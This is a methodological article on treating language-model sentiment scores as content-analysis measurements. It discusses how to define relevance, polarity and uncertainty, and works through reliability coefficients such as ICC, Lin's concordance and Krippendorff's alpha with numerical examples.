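# Using language-model sentiment scores as measurements: which reliability and validity tests of content analysis apply

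## LLM scores and what content analysis asks of a measurement

An LLM score is the number a large language model (LLM) returns when prompted to rate a text on a stated continuous scale. A researcher might ask for the polarity of a news article from -1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), or for the uncertainty it expresses from 0 to 1, and repeat the request for thousands of articles. The researcher then uses the scores as data in an index, a forecast or a regression.

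Content analysis turns texts into data by coding them systematically, using explicit rules that others can apply. Social scientists practised it long before language models existed, and they expect evidence that the codes are trustworthy before anyone draws conclusions from them. Most of that evidence comes from tests on the people who did the coding, and researchers disagree about how much of this testing applies to a model.

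### From text to number

Researchers ask for scores because many properties of texts vary by degree. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) gives ideological extremity and the severity of toxic language as examples. It also notes that studies of the same property often use different scales. Some rate toxicity on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, others in whole numbers from 1 to 5.

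The request is a prompt, a set of written instructions. A typical prompt assigns the model a role, supplies the text, defines the task and fixes the form of the answer, according to Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues (2025) in *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis*. They advise sending one text at a time because texts that share a prompt can affect each other's codes. A script usually sends the prompts and copies each returned number into a table.

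The model arrives at the number in the same way that it writes any other text. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, set out the steps. The software splits the whole input (instructions plus article) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a value $z_k$ for each of the $n$ tokens in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these values into the probability $P_k$ that token $k$ comes next:

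$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that researchers can often choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A polarity of 0.7 is therefore a short string of characters, and another run might have produced 0.6. Rewording the prompt also changes the probabilities, one reason Camuffo and colleagues call the model a "stochastic instrument".

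### Two indices built from LLM scores

In *Beyond Polarity*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) used LLM scores to predict the price of crude oil. They collected 29,153 energy articles from 2020 to 2025 through the data provider Alpha Vantage and drew a random sample of 8,639, stratified by month. They call this a 20% sample, but it is closer to 30%. They scored the sample with GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.2-3b, a small one from Meta.

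Both models received the same prompt, which cast them as a financial news analyst and asked them to score each article on relevance to energy markets, polarity, intensity (the strength of the sentiment), uncertainty and forwardness (how far the article looks ahead instead of back). Polarity runs from -1 to 1 and the other four scores from 0 to 1. The prompt instructed the models to rate relevance first and to leave the other fields empty if relevance was below 0.1.

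Dai and colleagues then averaged the scores by week, giving the more relevant articles more weight. If article $i$ has relevance $r_i$ and a score $w_i$ on one of the other dimensions, the figure for week $t$ is

$$\bar{w}_t = \frac{\sum_i r_i w_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

where the sums run over that week's articles. Suppose a week has just two articles, one with relevance 0.9 and polarity -0.6, the other with relevance 0.2 and polarity 0.5. The weekly polarity is (-0.54 + 0.10) / 1.1, or -0.40, while a plain average would give -0.05. A wrong relevance score can thus distort the polarity index even when every polarity score is right.

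They used the weekly figures to build features such as the spread of polarity within a week and its change since the week before. They added polarity scores from Alpha Vantage, plus polarity and intensity from FinBERT, a classifier fine-tuned on financial text, for a total of 31 features. A machine-learning method called LightGBM used different subsets of these to predict whether futures on West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a benchmark American crude, would rise the following week. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen rising week above a randomly chosen falling one; guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.569 with Alpha Vantage's score alone, 0.634 with GPT-4o alone, and 0.652 with GPT-4o and FinBERT. The last two are too close to separate, since each varied by about 0.055 (one standard deviation) between test periods.

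Dai and colleagues report correlations between models but no comparison with human coders. The polarity scores of GPT-4o and Llama correlated at 0.68 across articles and 0.53 across weekly averages. The two models agreed most on polarity. Dai and colleagues interpret these moderate correlations as a sign that the models provide complementary information. A content analyst who saw two coders diverge this much under identical instructions would suspect the instructions or the coders. The forecasts give some support to that suspicion. The two LLMs together reached an AUC of only 0.597, below GPT-4o alone, and Dai and colleagues suggest that Llama's scores may have added noise.

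A study of the Brazilian central bank has the same gap, as its author acknowledges. In *Reading Copom's Tone*, Santos (2026) measured the tone of 80 statements by Copom, the committee that sets Brazil's policy interest rate, from August 2016 to August 2026. An LLM sorted 1,498 sentences into hawkish (leaning towards higher rates), dovish (towards lower rates), neutral and out of context. It also picked out hawkish and dovish phrases and gave each a weight from 0 to 1. To get the index, Santos multiplies the number of hawkish sentences by the average weight of the hawkish phrases, subtracts the same product for the dovish side, and divides by the number of sentences, excluding those out of context. The index ranges from -1 to 1.

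The phrase weights affect the scores a good deal. The most hawkish statement, from August 2021, had 14 hawkish sentences, 4 neutral ones and no dovish ones, and scored 0.570. That implies an average phrase weight of about 0.73. With an average weight of 0.65, roughly the average for hawkish phrases in the whole sample, the same sentences would have scored 0.51.

Santos names the lack of a hand-labelled test set as the main limitation. The same model supplies both the classes and the weights, and without labels from economists nobody can say how accurate either is. The tone index correlates at 0.719 with a separate score for the committee's guidance about future rates, but Santos does not count this as independent validation because both numbers came from LLM prompts applied to the same documents. The oil-news correlations call for similar caution because the two LLMs were given the same articles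 and prompt.

### Coders, codebooks and constructs

Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, defines it as a technique for making "replicable and valid inferences from texts" (quoted by Camuffo and colleagues). A coder is the person or program that applies the coding rules to a text, traditionally a trained person. The codebook contains the written definitions and rules that coders follow. Halterman and Keith (2024) observe in *Codebook LLMs* that social scientists who code political texts almost always use one. A construct is the property that a score should measure, such as the uncertainty an article expresses. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the codebook has to specify what in a text counts as a sign of it. In the oil-news study, the prompt served as the codebook, with about one line for each score and a few extra rules.

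Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example of the traditional procedure. Five coders received 40 newspaper articles, chosen at random from a week's coverage of an election race. After training, each coder worked alone and rated the tone of the articles from 0 (the challenger is a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). Because several people rated the same articles, a researcher can check how much the ratings depend on the coder. If they depend heavily on the coder, the data tell the researcher more about the coders than about the articles' tone.

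### Three kinds of reliability, and validity

Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, distinguishes three kinds of reliability by the errors each can expose.

Stability means that the same coder gives the same text the same score on another occasion. GPT-4o would pass if it gave a report of a refinery fire a polarity of -0.6 in both March and April. A failure shows only that the one coder is inconsistent.

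Reproducibility means that different coders working independently from the same codebook give the same scores. For example, two analysts who had never discussed the refinery report would both score it -0.6 using the written definition of polarity. This is a harder test because it detects both inconsistency within each coder and differences in how coders understand the text or the rules.

Accuracy means that scores match an accepted standard, usually careful human coding. If a panel of energy specialists had agreed on a score of -0.6 for the report, an accurate model would also return -0.6. Only comparison with a standard can reveal a bias that all the coders share.

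Accuracy is therefore the strongest evidence, but it can only be tested against an accepted standard, and such standards are rare. Where one exists for a whole collection of texts, there is nothing left to code. Krippendorff concludes that reproducibility should be the usual test, provided that certain conditions are met. The coders must not discuss the task with each other, they must have no guidance beyond the written instructions, and their qualifications must be common enough for other people to replace them. Agreement is informative only when the coders had a real opportunity to disagree. Choosing close acquaintances as coders, or letting coders settle doubtful cases by discussion, raises agreement without making the data easier for outsiders to reproduce.

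Scores can be reliable in all three senses and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the evidence that scores measure the intended construct and support the intended use. Dai and colleagues want polarity to show whether an article is bullish or bearish for the oil price. A report of an attack on a pipeline is grim in tone but bullish for the price, so coders who all gave it -0.8 would agree perfectly but be wrong. Even accuracy helps only to the extent that the human standard captures the construct. Reliability and validity can also conflict. A rule that counts a keyword is trivial to replicate, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, but it usually misses much of what the researcher wanted to know.

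### One more coder, or an instrument

Researchers deciding which of these tests remain meaningful when the coder is a model can start from the position that a model is simply another coder. It takes the codebook as input and returns codes, so they can measure its agreement with other coders in the usual way.

Nakamura and colleagues offer the best evidence for this view. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen LLMs, the three authors and a group of crowd workers coded the texts using the same codebooks. Apart from one older and weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other. The LLMs disagreed among themselves mainly on the texts that humans also disagreed about. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among humans and between humans and capable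 LLMs. Nakamura and colleagues infer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that human labels should not automatically take precedence.

Models differ in accuracy, as human coders do. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on invented social media posts about academic research. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts. Llama 3.2 3B, the small model from the oil-news study, matched them on only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts. The high figures apply to clear cases, because Haman kept only posts that three stronger models labeled the same way, and then checked the labels by hand.

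The other position treats the model as a measuring instrument that needs its own tests. On this view, which *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) takes up, using an LLM counts as measurement only after validation shows that its output tracks the intended concept and not the model's priors, the expectations it absorbed in training. Agreement between two models cannot show this if they share the same priors. Results from yes-or-no tasks also reveal little about scores. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) argues that numerical output raises different kinds of problems, because models do not use numerical scales as human raters do. When Jo and colleagues changed a single feature of the rating scale, for example by replacing a range of 0 to 10 with -5 to 5, scores moved by about a tenth of the scale on average and roughly 20% of texts changed category. Jo and colleagues note from survey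 research that people also react to such changes, so this sensitivity alone does not distinguish models from people. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), which examines how papers in eight leading journals use LLMs, argues that researchers cannot assume any instrument is valid, including human coding.

Current practice follows both positions. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues describe some studies that add the LLM to a pool of human coders and compute agreement for each pair, but more studies compare it with a single set of agreed human codes. Camuffo and colleagues combine the two positions by holding a "synthetic coder" to the same standards as a human one and also asking researchers to vary the prompt, the model and the run. They had found that apparently minor choices, such as phrasing, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

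The two positions differ most clearly over what a coder is. Haman defines a coder as a specific combination of model version, prompt and sampling configuration. In traditional content analysis, the coder and the codebook are separate, and a reproducibility test changes the coder but keeps the codebook the same. A prompt belongs to both, so if Dai and colleagues had reworded their definition of uncertainty and got different scores from GPT-4o, they could have blamed an unclear codebook or concluded that they had used a different coder.

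## What relevance, polarity and uncertainty scores are meant to measure

A reliability test compares coders' scores, which only makes sense if the coders were trying to measure the same thing. Suppose two coders read a report that oil producers have cut output. One gives it a polarity of 0.8 because the oil price will rise, and the other gives it -0.8 because airlines will pay more for fuel. Both may be applying a sensible definition correctly. More training would not make their scores agree unless it settled which definition to use. Averaging the scores would give 0, the score for a neutral report, though neither coder thinks the report is neutral. The researcher therefore has to define polarity, relevance and uncertainty before comparing scores.

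### Relevance

An article's relevance depends on the topic, market or decision it is judged against. A feature on the history of a Texas oil field is relevant to someone searching for articles about oil, but useless to a trader deciding whether to buy crude futures this week. A report that drought has closed a shipping canal might matter to that trader even if it never mentions oil.

A relevance score between 0 and 1 can be read as a degree or as a probability. As a degree, a score of 0.3 for oil means that the article deals with oil to a limited extent, perhaps in a few paragraphs out of many. As a probability, it means there is a 30% chance that the article belongs to the category "about oil". The second reading assumes that every article either belongs to that category or doesn't.

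Research on economic policy uncertainty illustrates the second reading. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built a widely used index by counting newspaper articles that contained words for the economy, policy and uncertainty. As a check, they had students judge whether each of 12,000 articles discussed economic policy uncertainty. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, trained language models on those yes-or-no judgements. A score of 0.9 from one of these models means that a human reader would very probably put the article in the category, not that the article expresses a great deal of uncertainty.

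The two readings require different calculations. Adding up probabilities gives the expected number of articles in the category, provided the probabilities are accurate. When Hartley tried this on millions of historical articles, the small probabilities assigned to the many unrelated articles added up and diluted the real spikes. Hartley therefore recommends a cutoff for large collections, but the choice of cutoff partly determines what the category contains. Among articles with a negative tone from 1900 to 1950, raising the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.90 reduced the frequency of military terms by 59% and of terms for foreign nations by 70%. The link between rising policy uncertainty and falling share prices also disappeared. The stricter index instead measured mostly domestic economic news.

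The problem also affects, on a smaller scale, the oil-news study by Dai and colleagues, who weighted articles by relevance but applied no further relevance filter. Twenty articles with a relevance of 0.1 have a combined weight of 2.0, more than two articles at 0.9. This is defensible if 0.1 means that a tenth of each article concerns oil. But if it means a 10% chance that an article is about oil, about eighteen of the twenty are unrelated to oil, and their polarity scores are noise.

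### Polarity

Researchers use polarity for at least three things: the author's tone, how favourable the reported event is, and its expected effect on a price.

Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2020) set out to measure tone in *Measuring News Sentiment*. Fifteen research assistants at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rated 800 newspaper articles from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They were told to rate the feeling in the language and disregard the economic substance. For example, a report of very high growth could be negative if the writer feared that the economy was overheating, and a report of a sharp rise in inflation could be positive if the writer thought inflation had been too low.

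Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Conditions, Economic Perceptions, and Media Coverage of the United States Economy*, also call their construct tone, but define it as how far a story suggests that the economy is doing well. Under that definition, the report of very high growth could easily count as positive even if its writer was worried. The researchers asked coders separately whether the facts had influenced their answer and whether the journalist's presentation of them had. Those two answers at least let a researcher see which kind of tone a coder was responding to.

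They also treated tone as something that varies from reader to reader, rather than a fixed property of a story with one right answer. They told coders to judge whether a sentence gave "YOU" an indication of how the economy was performing. This affects reliability testing because, on this view, some disagreement between coders reflects differences between readers. The choice of coders also matters, because they represent a population. A single LLM score is then a poor substitute for a panel, however stable it is.

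Favourability also depends on whose interests count. Barberá and colleagues point out that real mean family income in the United States had risen by 30.2% overall since 1980, but had fallen by 7.3% for the bottom fifth and risen by over 93% for the top 5%. A story about those decades could be good or bad economic news depending on whose point of view the codebook specifies.

Kaplan, Mundani and colleagues (2024) used the third meaning, expected effect on a price, in *Unifying Economic and Language Models for Enhanced Sentiment Analysis*. Using supply and demand, they labeled news of an oil shortage positive, because it should raise the price, and news of a surplus negative. They then compared their labels for 18 headlines with those of FinBERT and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Both models labeled all three headlines about accidents negative, although these were positive under the price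 definition. GPT-3.5 also labeled two oil discoveries positive, although extra supply should lower the price.

Kaplan and colleagues count these labels as errors. But in their basic prompt they asked only for the sentiment of each headline, without mentioning price, and an explosion is bad news by most definitions that aren't based on price. When they added context, including an account of supply and demand, the model's agreement with their labels rose from 0.67 to 0.84 on the F1 score, where 1 means that every label matches. The missing definition therefore explains part of the gap, but not all of it, because GPT-3.5 still handled oil discoveries inconsistently when given the improved prompt. A test of eighteen headlines on an obsolete model is weak evidence about current models, but any coder given the basic prompt would face the same ambiguity.

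A definition of polarity based on price must specify which price. One of the three accidents was a fire at a refinery in Philadelphia, which Kaplan and colleagues labeled positive because they treat accidents as threats to supply. But refineries buy crude, so a fire that closes one can reduce demand for crude while making petrol scarcer. An oil specialist might reasonably have chosen the opposite label.

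### Uncertainty

Of the three scores, uncertainty has the most possible meanings. It could measure hedging words in the article, such as "may" and "unclear", doubt among the people quoted, or how hard the world is to predict, regardless of what anyone writes. These often occur together, but a journalist may hedge for legal reasons about something that is practically settled, and newspaper coverage can sound confident just before a crisis that nobody foresaw.

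Hedging words are the easiest sign of uncertainty to find, but a search for them misses many other expressions of it. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) re-examined the policy uncertainty index, which detected uncertainty by searching for the words "uncertain" and "uncertainty". A sentence beginning "It remains unclear whether the government will..." contains neither. They also found an article in which a man, asked whether the Mexican stock market would rise or plunge, "shakes his head in bewilderment". Any reader can tell that he is in doubt, although the sentence contains no hedging word.

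The kind of uncertainty a study should measure depends on its theory. An economist who thinks that unpredictable policy itself depresses investment needs to measure how unpredictable policy is, and newspaper text is only indirect evidence of that. Keith and colleagues suggest that firms may instead put off hiring because they perceive uncertainty, whether or not policy has become harder to predict. In that case, the study should measure the impression an article leaves on its readers, and human judgements are direct evidence of it.

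An uncertainty score must also specify what the uncertainty is about. Baker and colleagues limited their measure to uncertainty about who will make economic policy decisions, what those people will do and when, and what the economic effects will be. Under their coding guide, coders judged whether an article concerned "policy-related aspects of economic uncertainty, even if only to a limited extent". An article that discussed economic uncertainty and policy separately did not count unless it explicitly linked them.

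Uncertainty is also not the same as turmoil or bad news. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the partial US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, and fewer than 2% of them mentioned uncertainty. A coder with only a loose idea of what uncertainty means could easily have given those articles high uncertainty scores.

All of these properties belong to the article or the world, and they are separate from the model's confidence in its own score. For an article that says flatly that oil supply is impossible to forecast, a model might return an uncertainty score of 0.9, which describes the article, and assign that score a probability of 95%, which describes the model's output. Similarly, a model can be very sure that an article is only slightly positive, with a polarity of 0.1. Researchers who want the model's confidence have to collect it separately, just as Baker and colleagues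 had their student readers record how certain they were of each judgement. They can then use a human-coded sample to check whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### One definition in the paper, another in the prompt

Dai and colleagues defined their scores one way for readers of the paper and another way for the models, and the differences affect the scores.

| Score | Definition in the paper | Definition in the prompt |
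|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Information pertinent to WTI crude or the wider energy sector | Relevance to energy markets, including oil, gas, coal and energy policy |
| Polarity | Bullish or bearish outlook for crude oil prices | Overall sentiment toward energy markets, from very negative to very positive |
| Intensity | Strength or conviction, separating mildly from strongly worded articles of the same polarity | Strength of sentiment, from neutral or weak to very strong |
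| Uncertainty | Ambiguity, risk or lack of clarity about future market outcomes, including hedging and contested forecasts | Degree of uncertainty or ambiguity, as reflected in hedge words such as "may", "could" and "unclear" |

The models received only the definitions in the right-hand column. Under the prompt, a report on coal mine closures could correctly score 1.0 for relevance, and would then count as much in the weekly index as a report on crude production. Dai and colleagues justify the weights by how close a report is to WTI markets, but they did not ask the models to rate that.

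The change to polarity is more serious because it can reverse the sign. A glut of crude is bearish for the price. A model scoring sentiment "toward energy markets" might also rate the glut negative, if it scores the effect on producers, or positive, if it treats ample supply as good for markets. The prompt doesn't mention a price or specify whose perspective to use.

An article in which two analysts confidently make opposite forecasts would score high on uncertainty under the paper's definition, because the forecast is clearly contested. A coder who followed the prompt and looked for hedge words would score it low.

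The prompt also told the models that polarity and intensity are independent, but its only example was a strongly worded negative article with a polarity of -0.9 and an intensity of 0.9. A model could match that example by reusing the polarity score without its minus sign, and intensity would then add no information. The prompt needed examples in which the size of the polarity score differs from the intensity. A dry agency bulletin announcing the loss of a major pipeline might have a polarity of 0.9 and an intensity of 0.2, and a furious editorial about a tiny change in fuel tax might have the reverse. Statistical tests of validity are needed to check whether the models' polarity and intensity scores were in fact distinct.

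If the scores are used only to forecast prices, predictive accuracy is a fair defence against these concerns. But Dai and colleagues also draw a conclusion about what the scores mean. They found that features built from intensity and uncertainty were among the most important in their best forecasting model, and concluded that dimensions of sentiment beyond polarity carry predictive information. That conclusion depends on which definitions the language models applied.

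### Two headlines, several correct scores

Careful coders can score the same headline very differently. Two invented examples are "Producers slash oil output; crude surges as airlines face heavy losses" and "Nobody can predict next year's oil supply, energy agency declares". The scores below are illustrative.

| Headline | What the coder rates | Plausible score |
|---|---|---|
| Output cut | Polarity: tone of the wording | -0.3 |
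| Output cut | Polarity: expected effect on the crude price | 0.9 |
| Output cut | Polarity: favourability for airlines | -0.8 |
| Output cut | Polarity: sentiment toward energy markets | Anywhere from -0.5 to 0.7 |
| Unpredictable supply | Uncertainty: hedging in the wording | 0.0 |
| Unpredictable supply | Uncertainty: the agency's doubt about future supply | 0.9 |
| Unpredictable supply | Uncertainty: how hard supply really is to predict | 0.9 if the agency is right |

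The polarity scores for the output cut span most of the scale, and a coder could defend every one of them. The scores for sentiment toward energy markets also range widely, but for a different reason. The coder has a definition and still can't tell whether to consider producers, who gain from the higher price but sell less, or consumers, who lose.

In the second headline, the agency says without hedging that supply is unpredictable. A count of hedge words would therefore put the headline near the bottom of the scale, but a coder rating the agency's doubt about supply would put it near the top. The headline alone can't establish how unpredictable supply actually is, because the agency may be wrong.

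### What the codebook has to settle

A codebook for a continuous scale has to specify the unit of text, the target, what points along the scale mean, what zero means, and what to do when the scale doesn't apply.

The unit scored might be a headline, a sentence, a passage or a whole article. The choice of unit can change the sign of the score, since the output-cut story could have a strongly positive first paragraph about crude and ten negative ones about airlines. Small units also cause problems. Santos found that missing spaces in the source text had run some of the central bank's sentences together, so a merged segment could contain both hawkish and dovish phrases but receive only one class. For news about the economy, *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues, 2020) found advantages in coding segments of articles instead of single sentences.

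The target has to name the thing rated and the point of view, so "sentiment" alone is not enough. An adequate target would be "the effect on the price of WTI crude over the next week". For tone, the codebook should also say whose tone counts. Shapiro and colleagues wanted the journalist's tone, and warned raters not to substitute their own feelings about the news.

When a scale labels only its two ends, coders must decide what the values in between mean. Dai and colleagues described only the ends of most of their scales. Santos described bands for the strength of hawkish and dovish phrases: 0.1 to 0.3 for weak, 0.4 to 0.6 for moderate and 0.7 to 1.0 for strong. The prompt also listed three past statements as reference points, including March 2020 as an example of strongly dovish. The bands are an improvement, but they leave 0.35 and 0.65 undefined, so in practice they describe a scale with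 steps of a tenth. Describing the points on a scale doesn't guarantee a useful spread of scores. On a separate uncertainty scale from 0 to 3, all 80 statements scored 2 or 3.

On a scale from -1 to 1, a score of 0 needs the most care because it covers several different judgements. In the 2014 study of economic news, coders had separate options for neutral, mixed and not sure. A coder who could only return a number might enter 0 for all three. A report that oil output was flat last month is neutral. A report of a large output cut and a collapse in demand is mixed, and a trader would want to know about it. The headline about unpredictable supply leaves the direction of the price effect unknown.

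"Not applicable" differs from neutral because it means that the scale has nothing to measure. Santos's index excludes the 98 out-of-context sentences but includes the 631 neutral ones. Counting the 98 as neutral would have enlarged the index's denominator and moved some statements closer to zero just because they contained more names and administrative detail.

Dai and colleagues dealt with this by having fields left empty (null) for articles with a relevance below 0.1. Llama's average relevance fell to 0 in at least one week, so some articles must have met that condition. Yet they report that 3,608 of all 8,639 articles (41.7%) had a Llama polarity of zero, and they don't explain how they treated nulls. If their software converted nulls to zeros, off-topic articles entered the data as neutral. The relevance-weighted weekly average would hardly change, since such articles have very little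 weight. The spread of polarity within a week, another of their features, could change a lot if they calculated it without weights.

A short entry for price polarity could cover all of these points. The invented example below is for whole articles, and its target is the price of WTI crude over the following week.

| Score | When to use it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The article reports something likely to raise the price sharply, such as the loss of a major exporter's supply |
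| 0.5 | It reports moderate upward pressure, such as a modest extension of existing output cuts |
| 0 | It discusses supply or demand but gives no reason to expect a price change, such as flat monthly output |
| -0.5 | It reports moderate downward pressure, such as a small fall in a large importer's purchases |
| -1 | It reports something likely to lower the price sharply, such as the sudden end of a large output cut |
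| Null, marked "direction unknown" | It expects the price to move but gives no basis for saying which way |
| Null, marked "not applicable" | It contains nothing that bears on the supply, demand or price of crude |

Coders would use the scores in between for intermediate cases. For mixed articles they would score the net effect and add a separate mark, to distinguish an article with two large opposing forces from one with none. Under this entry, the output-cut headline has a high positive score whatever happens to the airlines, and the headline about unpredictable supply has no polarity score.

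An entry of this length won't settle every case. Baker and colleagues gave their student readers a 65-page manual, training and weekly team meetings. Keith and colleagues counted 17 pages of "hard calls" in the coding guide, on difficult or ambiguous articles. Because a model can't attend the meetings, any decision the team reached there would have to go into the prompt. Krippendorff's rule against unwritten guidance similarly requires such decisions to be written down for human coders.

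Even so, agreement was only moderate. Keith and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for the 2,150 articles that more than one student had coded, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then had ten new annotators code 37 of the articles with much shorter instructions. Alpha was 0.21 for articles on which the students had agreed unanimously and 0.27 for the others. The shorter instructions may have lowered agreement, but the samples were too small and the annotators too different to be sure. The new annotators' labels matched the students' labels in 70% of pairs for the unanimous articles and in 50% for the others. Keith and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that some articles are inherently ambiguous, in which case some disagreement would remain however well a researcher defined the construct.

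## Measuring agreement on a continuous scale

Two coders answering a yes-or-no question either agree or disagree, but on a continuous scale they rarely give exactly the same score. The size of the gap then matters, because 0.6 is far closer to 0.7 than to -0.6. Coders can also rank texts identically while using the scale differently. One may score all texts higher than the other does, which is a difference in severity, or may use a narrower part of the scale. Some agreement coefficients ignore these differences and others don't, so the same two coders can show perfect agreement on one coefficient and poor agreement on another.

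In the invented example below, coders A and B have scored the polarity of five articles.

| Article | Coder A | Coder B | A minus B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.8 | -0.1 | -0.7 | 0.49 |
| 2 | -0.4 | 0.1 | -0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | -0.3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | -0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Each of B's scores is 0.3 plus half of A's score. B's scores are therefore more favourable on average (0.3 against 0) and cover half as much of the scale.

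### Pearson correlation

If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two scores for article $i$, and $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the coders' averages, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i-\bar{A})(B_i-\bar{B})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i-\bar{A})^2 \sum_i (B_i-\bar{B})^2}}$$

The numerator is 0.80 and the denominator is the square root of 1.60 × 0.40, also 0.80. So the correlation is exactly 1.00, even though one coder gave the first article -0.8 and the other gave it -0.1.

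Vallejos (2026) explains in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* that correlation measures how close two coders' paired scores lie to any straight line, whereas agreement requires them to lie on the line where both scores are equal. Adding a constant to one coder's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation of 0.68 between GPT-4o and Llama in the oil-news study therefore does not show whether one model scored the news more favourably than the other.

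### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat the score that coder $j$ gives to text $i$ as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is how far the text's true score lies from it, $c_j$ is the coder's severity, and $v_{ij}$ is everything else, or noise. If $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the last three, the ICC has a consistency form and an absolute-agreement form:

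$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2} \qquad \text{ICC(A,1)} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

The consistency form differs only in leaving out severity. The 1 means that the coefficient describes a single coder's scores, not an average over coders.

To estimate the variances, a researcher calculates three quantities called mean squares. For $k$ coders and $n$ texts, the mean square for texts is $k$ times the variance of the texts' average scores, and the mean square for coders is $n$ times the variance of the coders' averages. The residual mean square comes from the variation left over. In the example these are 0.45, 0.225 and 0.05. Then

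$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \frac{0.45-0.05}{2} = 0.20 \qquad \sigma_c^2 \approx \frac{0.225-0.05}{5} = 0.035 \qquad \sigma_v^2 \approx 0.05$$

The consistency form is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.80, and the absolute-agreement form is 0.20 / 0.285, or 0.70. If B had scored every article exactly 0.3 higher than A, the consistency form would have been 1.00. It is lower because B also uses a narrower range, which the formula counts as noise.

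Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement values, because a consistency value that is much higher suggests that some coders score systematically higher than others. They also test for this difference by dividing the mean square for coders by the residual mean square. Here the ratio is 4.5, below the 7.71 needed for significance at the 5% level, so five articles are too few to confirm even a difference of 0.3.

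Researchers sometimes confuse the two forms, partly because many publications label absolute agreement ICC(2,1) and consistency ICC(3,1). *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) reports an ICC(3,1) of 0.84 as evidence of "absolute consistency" among three annotators. It gives the formula for consistency, so the annotators could have differed in severity by any amount without lowering the coefficient.

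### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lin's concordance coefficient compares two coders directly:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2S_{AB}}{S_A^2+S_B^2+(\bar{A}-\bar{B})^2}$$

$S_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two sets of scores, and $S_A^2$ and $S_B^2$ are their variances. In the example, this gives (2 × 0.16) / (0.32 + 0.08 + 0.09), or 0.65. Without the 0.09, which comes from the difference in severity, the result would be 0.80, the same as the consistency ICC.

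The coefficient also equals Pearson's correlation multiplied by a correction for differences in average and spread. Since the correlation here is 1.00, the coefficient is below 1 only because of the correction. Software packages can give slightly different values on small samples. The calculation above divides the sums of squares by the number of texts, as does *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* (2023). Vallejos divides by one less, which would give 0.68.

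### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Observed disagreement, $D_o$, is how much the coders' scores for the same text actually differ. Expected disagreement, $D_e$, is how much they would differ if the scores had nothing to do with the texts. The size of a disagreement depends on the kind of data. For interval data, where equal gaps between numbers mean equal differences, it is the square of the difference between two scores. (Whether LLM scores form such an even scale is a separate question.)

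Observed disagreement compares scores of the same text. It is the average of the last column of the table:

$$D_o = \frac{0.49+0.25+0.09+0.01+0.01}{5} = 0.17$$

Expected disagreement ignores which text and which coder a score came from. Put all ten scores in one pool and compare each with every other. There are 45 pairs, such as -0.8 and 0.7, with a squared difference of 2.25, or 0.4 and 0.5, with 0.01. The 45 squared differences add up to 22.25, so

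$$D_e = \frac{22.25}{45} = 0.494 \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.17}{0.494} = 0.66$$

Squaring gives large gaps a lot of influence. The first article alone accounts for 58% of the observed disagreement. Replacing squares with absolute differences would reduce this influence, but Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, warns that it biases alpha strongly downward.

With more than two coders, $D_o$ averages over every pair of coders who scored the same text. Hayes and Krippendorff proposed alpha as the standard measure because it works for any number of coders, any type of scale and incomplete data.

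### How severity affects each coefficient

| Coefficient | Value for A and B | Effect of a difference in severity | Effect of a difference in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | None | None |
| ICC, consistency | 0.80 | None | Lowers it |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.70 | Lowers it | Lowers it |
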